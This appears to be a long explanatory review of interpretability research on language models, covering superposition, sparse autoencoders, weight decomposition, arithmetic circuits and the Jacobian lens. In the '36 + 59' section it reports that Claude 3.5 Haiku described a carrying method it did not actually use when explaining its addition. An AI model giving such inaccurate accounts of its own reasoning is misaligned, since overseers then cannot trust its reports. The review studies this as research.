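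Researchers have observed that many neurons are polysemantic. One hypothesis about the cause is superposition, in which a network fits in extra features by giving them overlapping directions.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce superposition in a network small enough to draw. The network receives five numbers, x, compresses them into two, h, and outputs a reconstruction of the original five, x′:

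- h = Wx
- x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each of the five numbers stands for a feature. It is 0 with a probability called the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The i-th column of W, written W_i, is the direction that represents feature i in the two-dimensional space. Training minimises

Σ_i I_i · (x_i − x′_i)²,

where I_i is the importance of feature i. The result depends on the sparsity:

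| Sparsity | What the network learns |
|---|---|
| 0% | The two most important features at right angles, and nothing about the other three |
| 80% | The four most important features as two pairs, with opposite directions in each pair |
| 90% | All five features, arranged as a pentagon |

To see what the pentagon costs, we can choose its weights by hand. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and all other pairs are 144° apart. Let each direction have a squared length of 1.447, and let every bias be −0.447. If the active features have the value 1, the network outputs the following:

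| Active features | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.447, 1.447, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 0.447, 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, its two neighbours receive 1.447 × cos 72° = 0.447, which the bias cancels. The other two features receive negative values, which ReLU sets to zero. When features 1 and 3 are both active, they largely cancel each other, and the network's output wrongly shows feature 2, which lies between them, as active. Elhage and colleagues call such effects interference.

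Sparsity makes these errors rare. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features are active together in 8% of cases, compared with 26% at 80% sparsity. At 0% sparsity, all five are always active, so the pentagon would be useless.

For a network without the ReLU, the loss is roughly

Σ_i I_i · (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_(i≠j) I_j · (W_i·W_j)².

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In this case, representing more features than there are dimensions never reduces the loss. With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds nothing to the loss when only one feature is active, which explains why features first share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions.

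A smaller case shows when it is better for features to share a dimension. Suppose a network has to fit two features into one dimension, and each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The first has an importance of 1 and the second a lower importance, I. If the network gives them opposite directions and has no bias, they cancel whenever both are active, which makes the average loss p²(1 + I). Dropping the second feature makes it pI. Sharing is therefore better if p is less than I/(1 + I), which is close to 50% for features of nearly equal importance but only 9% if the second is a tenth as important. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance, and found a similarly abrupt change between ignoring a feature and storing it in superposition.

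The loss does not specify a pentagon, so the network learned this arrangement. But Elhage and colleagues built the data from independent, sparse features, and real text may not have this form. They say it is very unclear how far the results apply to real networks. Larger networks would at least have room for superposition, since the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

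### Several meanings without superposition

Bricken and colleagues give an example in which one neuron becomes polysemantic for a different reason. Four features, A, B, C and D, are equally common and never occur together, and each determines the next token. The network has a single neuron that is either on or off.

If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts the next token perfectly in a quarter of cases and guesses among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. This isn't superposition, because the network doesn't store the two features separately.

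The team had hoped to avoid polysemantic neurons by training models with very sparse activations. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons still had several meanings. Features can also lie along mixtures of neurons when there are fewer features than neurons, as in the rotated image network of Bau and colleagues. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence for superposition. In 2026, some researchers argued against superposition as an explanation of language models.

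### A second network that looks for features

Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton later used to find the missing curve detectors, look for features without knowing in advance what they are. For an activation vector x, such as the values of all 512 neurons at one text position, an autoencoder calculates

- f_i = ReLU(e_i·(x − b) + c_i)
- x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i·d_i.

Here f_i is the activation of feature i, and d_i is the feature's direction. The vectors e_i and the constants c_i determine when each feature is active, and b is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

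|x − x̂|² + λ · Σ_i f_i.

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activations so that only a few features are active at a time, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Each direction has a length of 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

The penalty can also make the autoencoder learn features that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network represents lamps with one neuron and beds with another, and both have an activation of 1. With separate features for lamps and beds, the penalty is 2λ. A single "lamp and bed" feature, halfway between the two neurons, needs an activation of only 1.414, so the penalty is 1.414λ. If lamps and beds often appear together, the autoencoder may learn the combination even if the rest of the network always processes them separately.

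Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from their one-layer model. The main autoencoder had 4,096 features for the model's 512 neurons. One of these features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. When the activation is above 5, the share rises to 98%. The feature is inactive on some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", where another feature is active instead.

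No single neuron responds to Arabic script as this feature does. The researchers searched for neurons with Arabic script among the 20 examples that activated them most strongly, and found only one, which had a single Arabic example. The feature's direction combines many neurons, 27 of which have coefficients of at least 0.1 in absolute value.

The strongest evidence that the model uses the feature is that changing the feature changes the output. The autoencoder receives only the activations, so it has no information about what the model does with them. Yet subtracting the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When the researchers fixed features at a high value while the model generated text, the text matched their interpretation of the feature. A pattern that existed only in the training text would probably not have these effects.

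The researchers had chosen the Arabic feature because it was easy to check, so they also rated a wider sample. In blind ratings, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. In another test, Anthropic's language model Claude used explanations of features and neurons to judge which tokens each one makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

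In 2024 Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger commercial model, and reported finding complex, abstract features. At that size, nobody can examine most of the features by hand, so researchers depend on automated scores.

### Readable features in random transformers

An autoencoder can also find readable features in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They repeated this on each model before training, and on copies whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. In a further control, they kept the trained model but gave it fresh random noise in place of every token, so the same word produced a different input each time it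 occurred.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations of 100 features from each autoencoder. It was then given texts with highlighted tokens and used each explanation to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control was close to chance. The random networks scored worse when the models were small, which fits an earlier control. Bricken and colleagues had shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found many features for single tokens, such as "file", but little else they could interpret.

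The examples from the random networks suggest why the scores were high. One feature is active on "papers", another on "small" and a third on "tasks". As in the untrained copy of BERT, the activations still depend on the individual words, and a language model can easily explain a feature that responds to only one word. The readable structure here comes mainly from the vocabulary, which the random network passes on.

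Heap and colleagues found a clearer difference when they measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. Let p_t be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, measured on the examples that activate it most. The entropy is

H = −Σ_t p_t · log₂ p_t.

Entropy is 0 for a feature that responds only to "papers" and 3 for one that responds equally to eight different tokens. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In random models, it was usually lower and didn't increase in the same way.

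The noise control had the highest entropy, so high entropy alone is not evidence of learning. The control's features were active on many tokens for no describable reason. The trained models stood out for having features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. Heap and colleagues call their measure preliminary and don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. Their result shows that a high average score is not enough to establish that a network learned the features.

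The random weights may also contribute some structure. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues passed data through small random networks and measured how well a few features could describe the output. A few features described it well even when the input was noise. The researchers found some evidence that random networks preserve sparse structure in the input and some that the networks add to it, but could not tell which effect matters more in transformers.

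### Different features each time, and what they leave out

Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when they start from different random weights. If features were simply there to be found, repeated searches should find the same ones, so the choice of autoencoder affects which features are found.

Some features are more stable than this suggests. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from different random weights, with its own autoencoder, and looked for counterparts of four features. The activations of the closest matches correlated with those of the originals at 0.91 for Arabic script, 0.92 for DNA sequences, 0.92 for Hebrew and 0.85 for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. Since a different network also produced these features, they are unlikely to be accidents of one autoencoder. But all four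 respond to text with distinctive characters, which is easy to separate from other text, so these features may not be typical.

The number of features also depends on the size of the autoencoder. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger autoencoders has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Researchers call this feature splitting. Each narrow feature may be easy to explain, but their number grows with the autoencoder, so it is doubtful that the network itself contains a definite list of features.

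Autoencoders also leave part of the activations unexplained. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with their main autoencoder's reconstruction, the model lost 21% of the benefit it normally gets from the MLP layer. With an autoencoder of 131,072 features, it lost 5.5%. Both figures understate how much is not understood, because the reconstructions use every feature, including those that nobody can interpret.

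A small increase in loss can also mean a large drop in ability. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that when OpenAI replaced the activations in one layer of GPT-4 with a reconstruction from 16 million features, the model performed only as well as one trained with 10% of the original computing power. The reconstruction might have missed rare features that a larger autoencoder would find, or computation that doesn't divide into sparse features.

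### Dividing up the weights

Even a perfect list of features would describe only the information in a layer, not how the weights compute it. Some researchers therefore decompose the weights themselves. Early attempts, in 2022 and 2023, looked for interpretable directions using singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple parts. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, a 2025 method summarised in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), instead uses training to split a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. For each input, it selects the few components that contribute most to the output, and training adjusts the components so that these few are enough to reproduce that output.

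*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a method that requires less computation. It divides each weight matrix into simple pieces of the form u·vᵀ, where v determines what the piece reads from the activations and u determines what it writes. A second network learns to predict which pieces are necessary for a given input.

The toy model of superposition can be used to test decomposition methods because its correct decomposition is known. Its matrix W has a column for each feature. If only feature 1 is active, Wx uses only the first column, since the others are multiplied by 0. The correct decomposition should therefore have one piece per feature, with that feature's column and zeros everywhere else. A neuron-by-neuron analysis could not separate the five features this way, because there are only two hidden units. Bushnaq and colleagues report that parameter decomposition can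 recover known mechanisms in toy models, including ones that use superposition. Earlier researchers also used it to find induction heads in a transformer trained on an artificial version of the induction task.

The method that Bushnaq and colleagues developed in 2026, called VPD, goes further by decomposing all the attention and MLP layers of a small language model. Let g be the predicted importance of a piece on one input, from 0 for unnecessary to 1 for essential. The method multiplies each piece by a number m between g and 1, so it can weaken an unnecessary piece to any degree but can't change an essential one. The loss has five terms:

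L = β₁·L_adversarial + β₂·L_random + β₃·L_importance + β₄·L_frequency + β₅·L_remainder.

The first two terms measure how much the model's predictions change when the method chooses the values of m to do as much damage as possible or chooses them at random. The third keeps the number of necessary pieces low. The fourth discourages pieces that are necessary on too many inputs, since these might combine unrelated jobs. The last keeps the sum of the pieces close to the original weights. The coefficients β determine how much each term counts.

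Testing so many combinations matters because pieces that seem unnecessary when removed together might be cancelling each other out. If one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one changes the logit by 3, so the method has to count both as necessary. The same test discourages splitting one piece into many. If the method replaced a piece with ten near-copies for different contexts and marked only one as necessary at a time, restoring the other nine would make the output far too large.

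The number of pieces VPD used stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available ranged from half to four times the usual amount. Bushnaq and colleagues compared this with transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate an MLP layer, whose number of active features grew roughly in line with the number available. This is evidence that VPD's pieces depend less than transcoder features on how many are made available, but it doesn't show that they are the network's own parts.

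### How much of a language model the pieces explain

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million weights. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back, which contain more than half of the weights, and decomposed the remaining 28 million (approximately). About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 were necessary at each text position. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different sets of pieces. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

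| Pieces in the model | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unnecessary pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The pieces marked as unnecessary must therefore still do something. Stronger attacks also broke the decomposition. The divergence from the original predictions, where 0 means identical predictions, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most damaging strengths and 25.3 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks is not necessarily desirable, but this leaves open how much resistance a correct decomposition should have.

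The analysis of attention shows why the pieces may be better units than heads. One head in the second layer gives most of its attention to the previous token, like the previous-token heads in earlier circuits. But this behaviour comes mainly from two pieces that span several heads. One acts at the current position, and the other acts at the positions that the current position might attend to. Removing their joint contribution eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been substantial. Studying one head at a time would have found only part of this mechanism.

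Circuits made of these pieces can still be misleading if the test is too easy. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 pieces that predicted the bracket correctly with everything else removed. When they partly restored the other pieces in the most damaging way, the prediction failed completely. A search that included this kind of damaging restoration kept 162 pieces for the same prediction one word earlier, after "u".

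They also used their understanding to edit the model. They chose a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and changed what it writes, so that the model would complete them as surprised faces, ":o". The edit worked. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same goal with fewer side effects than the edit, while fine-tuning on ten examples had fewer side effects nearby but more elsewhere. The edit is good evidence that this piece has the role they assigned to it, since they predicted the result from what the piece reads and writes.

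### Towards larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) combines weight decomposition with a sparse autoencoder. Its method, ASPD, links each piece of a weight matrix to one activation feature and uses the piece only when that feature is active. ASPD trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix, while VPD relies on the model's final output.

They tested both methods on one matrix in each of three models. A language model saw four texts on which a piece was active and one taken from a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

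| Model | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

VPD's results in its original four-layer model may not carry over to larger ones, but the evidence for this is a comparison by the developers of a competing method. Heap and colleagues found that readable features can come from the vocabulary, so high scores for ASPD don't show that training produced the pieces it finds.

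Cao and colleagues also removed pieces from the weights and measured the effects with a separate autoencoder. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the pieces they selected for a target feature changed that feature, relative to all others, 6.7 times as much as removing random pieces did. For VPD the ratio was 0.9. This is better evidence that ASPD's pieces have specific effects, but the target features again come from an autoencoder and are subject to its uncertainties.

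Decomposing one matrix of Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, does not explain the whole model. The largest model to which Cao and colleagues applied ASPD throughout its layers is GPT-2 small, where they decomposed 72 matrices into 442,368 pieces. They used these pieces to revisit the task with Mary and John. In one of the S-inhibition heads, removing two pieces largely suppressed the attention that Wang and colleagues had described, so the method could identify parts of a known mechanism inside a head. Other pieces were too general, such as one that represents "a token after a name" instead of "the token after John".

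ASPD also omits VPD's requirement that unnecessary pieces be removable in any combination, because adding such terms had mixed or harmful effects in Cao and colleagues' tests. The two methods use different standards for what counts as a part of the network. Until both methods find the same parts, or an independent test supports one of them, at least some of the structure they find may come from the methods themselves.

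### Networks trained to be readable

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained transformers with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has few connections, and reported that these models have interpretable circuits. Bricken and colleagues had earlier tried making the activations sparse, rather than the weights, without success.

A weight-sparse transformer still learns its own algorithm, because forcing weights to zero doesn't specify which steps to use. But the researchers chose the constraint to make that algorithm easier to read. A circuit in such a model shows that gradient descent can find a readable solution when connections are scarce. An ordinary transformer can spread the same task over many more connections and may solve it differently.

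## Arithmetic, counting and multi-step inference in language models, 2024–2026

Ordinary language models learn to add from general text. In 2024 and 2025, three groups of researchers gave different accounts of how the models add: by applying many narrow rules, by rotating numbers around circles, or by working out the answer's rough size and last digit separately.

### Thousands of narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Using activation patching, they found that a few attention heads in Llama3-8B copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The score depends on how close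 the correct answer's logit comes to the highest logit, so a circuit can score well without always ranking the correct answer first.

The circuit still worked when the researchers kept only 200 neurons (about 1.5%) in each of these later MLP layers. Many of the neurons follow a simple pattern. One is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to properties such as the first number being even. Each of these patterns makes 158 slightly more likely as the answer to 226 − 68, and together they can make it the most likely answer.

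Nikankin and colleagues listed the patterns they had seen and counted a neuron as following one if its most activating prompts overlapped sufficiently with the prompts that fit the pattern. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 selected neurons followed at least one pattern. With so many patterns to choose from, some neurons would match one by chance, so the ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons that followed one pattern lowered accuracy on prompts that fit it by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other prompts by less. Removing neurons for several of the patterns a prompt fit did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons for patterns it did not fit.

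Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", somewhere between a general algorithm and memorised answers. In copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, the rules developed gradually. Even in the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well, removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. The researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism.

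### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how models represent numbers. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark approximated the activations for a number a with a weighted sum of nine quantities: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period of 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the period of 10 gives the last digit. They call this structure a generalised helix because a circle combined with a straight line forms a helix.

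To test whether GPT-J uses it, they ran the model on one sum and replaced the activations for its first number with the helix for another number. They then measured how much the logit of the new correct answer increased:

| Replacement | Increase in logit |
|---|---|
| The real activations for the other number | 8.34 |
| Helix, nine quantities | 7.21 |
| The nine directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 |
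| Polynomial in a, nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result isn't only due to having nine adjustable parameters. The helix did worse than the nine directions on three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, which suggests that the model also represents numbers in other ways.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 form a helix for a + b, and later layers convert it into logits. The model needed only about 1% of the neurons to answer 80% of the prompts. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance.

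Kantamneni and Tegmark call this process the Clock, the name for the angle-adding algorithm in small modular-addition networks. They could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b, and only hypothesise that the model uses the trigonometric identities. The disputed Pizza algorithm also ends with the angle for a + b, so finding that angle is not enough to identify the Clock.

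### Tracing one prompt through a replacement model

The third account of addition comes from attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic developed to trace how a model arrives at a particular next token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates all the MLP layers together instead of a single one. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Putting these features in place of the MLP neurons gives the replacement model.
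2. For the prompt under study, add the transcoder's errors back in and fix the attention weights at their original values. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to every later feature and to the output. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, its contribution is 1.5.
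4. Remove features and connections with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%. A graph can still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so a person then groups related features and labels them.
5. Change the features in the original model and check whether its activations and output change as the graph predicts.

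The last step is essential because a replacement that matches the output could compute it differently. Without the corrections, the replacement using the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in only 50% of test cases. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence. The corrections make the match exact, but nobody can interpret them. Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph can show what information moves between positions but not why the model attends to those positions.

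### 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic had released in 2024. Their transcoder had 30 million features. For 36 + 59, the graph contains two main paths:

- On the rough path, features for numbers of about the right size activate one for "something near 36 plus something near 60". This activates a feature for a sum near 92.
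- On the exact path, features for the last digits activate one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". This activates a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Suppose "near 92" means 88 to 97. Only one number in this range ends in 5, so the two paths together give 95. If the rough path allowed twice as many numbers, 85 might also fit. Neither path needs an explicit step to carry a 1 from the ones to the tens.

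When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same kinds of features as before, but not the school method. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add separately. The graph is incomplete, so it can't rule out every trace of carrying, but the model's explanation left out the steps the researchers found.

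The feature for digits 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In one academic citation, the model must predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998, with the last digit expected from 9 + 9 = 18. A memorised list of sums would not explain why the same feature works in citations.

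### Whether the three accounts conflict

The accounts agree more than their names suggest. On a helix, the circle with period 10 gives the last digit and the circle with period 100 gives the rough size. If the sum is 95, a possible answer c gets these scores from the two circles:

| Answer c | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 94 | 0.809 | 0.998 | 1.807 |
| 85 | 1 | 0.809 | 1.809 |
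| 45 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The circle with period 10 can't distinguish 95 from 85 or 45, and the circle with period 100 barely distinguishes it from 94. Together they favour the correct answer, much like the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A neuron that responds to only part of the circle with period 100 would be active for a range of results, like many of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Nikankin and colleagues, so the same neurons may well appear in both accounts.

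The accounts do differ on how the model combines the two numbers. Rotation would apply one rule to all pairs of digits, whereas Lindsey and colleagues describe a lookup table with separate features for particular pairs. But a model could use circles to store the digits and a table to add them. For example, let a neuron compute

ReLU(cos(2π(a − 6)/10) + cos(2π(b − 9)/10) − 1.9).

The neuron's activation is 0.1 if a ends in 6 and b ends in 9. For all other pairs, the cosines add up to at most 1.809, so the activation is 0. The neuron therefore acts as one entry in a lookup table, with two circular representations as its input.

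There is strong evidence that these models represent numbers as a helix, but weaker evidence that they use the helix to add. Whether a set of narrow rules counts as an algorithm depends partly on the definition. Nikankin and colleagues say it doesn't, because the rules fail on some sums that a general procedure would get right.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this through a memorised connection between Dallas and Austin, or by first identifying the state as Texas. The attribution graph contains both a direct connection from Dallas to Austin and a path through features for Texas.

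Lindsey and colleagues tested the second path in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but hardly affected the Texas features. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

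The replacement is the most convincing of these tests, because the model named the capital of the state the researchers had chosen. It also worked with regions that are not US states, although some required a stronger intervention. The result shows that the model can use the state to find the capital on this prompt, though the direct connection may also contribute to the answer.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

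To test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku looks for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of a line, Lindsey and colleagues gave it a first line ending in "grab it". The model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". The attribution graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

These features affected the rest of the line as well as its last word. The "rabbit" features, for example, made the model more likely to write "like", which helps set up the comparison with a starving rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote towards "habit" instead. The researchers could change the final word this way only if they changed the features at the line break.

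The researchers then added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended the next line with the chosen word. One line they present as a success ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit", so the count may include close substitutes. Still, the model wrote lines in which the chosen word made sense at the end, whereas a feature that only made "green" more likely everywhere would tend to put the word at the start of the line.

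Lindsey and colleagues found planning features in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always plan. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and say that even these graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The published cases therefore show that these processes occur, but don't establish how common they are.

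Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* independently tested the method on how GPT-2 small compares numbers, for which other researchers had found a circuit in 2023. The transcoders revealed relevant features, including some for odd and even numbers that Goodfire had not expected, but the results differed in some ways from the earlier circuit.

### Counting characters before a line break

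Some texts break every line at about the same width. To predict the next line break, a model must track how many characters are in the current line, although it receives tokens rather than characters. In 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues reported that a language model represents this count as a position on a curve, and that attention heads compare positions on such curves to determine how close the line is to its limit.

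A simplified example shows why a curve is useful here. Attention scores are products, so if the model stored a count of n simply as the number n, the score for a limit of 40 would be 40n. It would continue to rise after the line reached 40 characters. If the model instead places the counts around a circle with 100 positions, the score is cos(2π(n − 40)/100):

| Characters so far | Score on a straight line | Score on a circle |
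|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,200 | 0.809 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 1 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 0.809 |

Comparing the two positions on the circle gives the highest score when the count matches the limit. Rotating one position first moves the peak, so a head can also respond most strongly when, say, five characters remain.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) later used the same kind of task to test whether a model uses one representation of a number for every purpose. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they asked a Claude model either to continue a passage with lines of fixed width or to state the length of a line. They located the model's representation of the number as a word and changed counts in the forties to counts in the sixties. The model then answered 65 instead of 46 when asked for the length, and S instead of F when asked for the first letter of the number. But when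 it continued the passage, it broke the line in the same place as before.

This pattern held across eleven passages. The model must represent the line's length somehow to break the line correctly, but it evidently doesn't have to use the same representation as when it talks about the length.

### The Jacobian lens

The researchers found these representations with a method they call the Jacobian lens. It needs no transcoder and no labels. For each layer ℓ, it calculates

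J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h_ℓ,t affects h_final,t′. The average covers many pairs of positions in 1,000 texts. To read an activation h, the lens multiplies it by J_ℓ and then converts the result into a score for every token, using the model's usual method.

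Averaging across texts separates a concept from its effect in one context. Suppose that increasing an activation in one direction raises the logit of "spider" by 0.3 in each of three texts, but raises the logit of "8" by 0.6 in only one of them, which is about the number of legs a spider has. The average increases are 0.3 for "spider" and 0.2 for "8", so the lens associates the direction more strongly with "spider".

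When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activation, leaving everything else unchanged. This changed the model's answer from 8 to 6, an error that meets Harding's misrepresentation condition.

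On 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, swapping the intermediate concept produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The "ant" direction might already partly encode "6", the number of legs an ant has, so the researchers also tried swapping the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has.

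In Opus 4.5, the lens also showed intermediate results in the order a person would calculate them. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, and finally 49 in the last layers. Intermediate steps therefore appear in arithmetic in a newer model, as well as in the older model's city-to-capital case.

### A shared space for concepts

Replacing the representation of Texas with that of California changes one kind of answer. If several parts of the model use the same representation, replacing it should change several kinds of answer. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the representation of "France" with that of "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered all of them as if they were about China.

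Results were less consistent in the larger test, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The expected new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had detected only weakly before the swap, so the model may also represent these concepts in ways that the lens misses.

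The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that a small number of lens directions can describe. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, with about 25 directions active at a time. To test whether the J-space has a special role, they represented each intermediate concept by its average activation over several prompts, without using the lens, and split this average into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping only the inside part changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they prevented the outside part from affecting the J-space in later layers, the success rate for swapping the outside part fell to 6%.

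Some of this advantage is expected, because the lens selects directions for their influence on the model's words. It is more informative that this influence depends on the task. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one in a Spanish passage, the model changed its answer when asked to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

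### What the model can still do without it

Gurnee and colleagues then removed much, but not all, of the J-space at once. They ablated the ten strongest lens directions at each position in a range of middle layers. They spared the directions for tokens the model was likely to output next, because removing those would damage the answer itself as well as the reasoning behind it.

| Little affected, even by the strongest ablation | Worse than the smaller model Haiku 4.5 after ablation |
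|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Questions with an unstated intermediate step |
| Finding an answer in a given text | Recalling facts without answer options |
| Judging sentiment | Summarising and translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Completing analogies |
| Finding the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets |

The strongest ablation reduced accuracy on questions with an intermediate step almost to zero, but changed most predictions in ordinary text much less. On school mathematics problems, the model was more robust to ablation when it could write out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own output.

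Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survive without the J-space as "automatic" and compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory of how information becomes conscious in people. They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as not needing the J-space. Automatic tasks would then survive by definition, so their survival would not test the comparison. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, note in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report changed partly in response to their questions.

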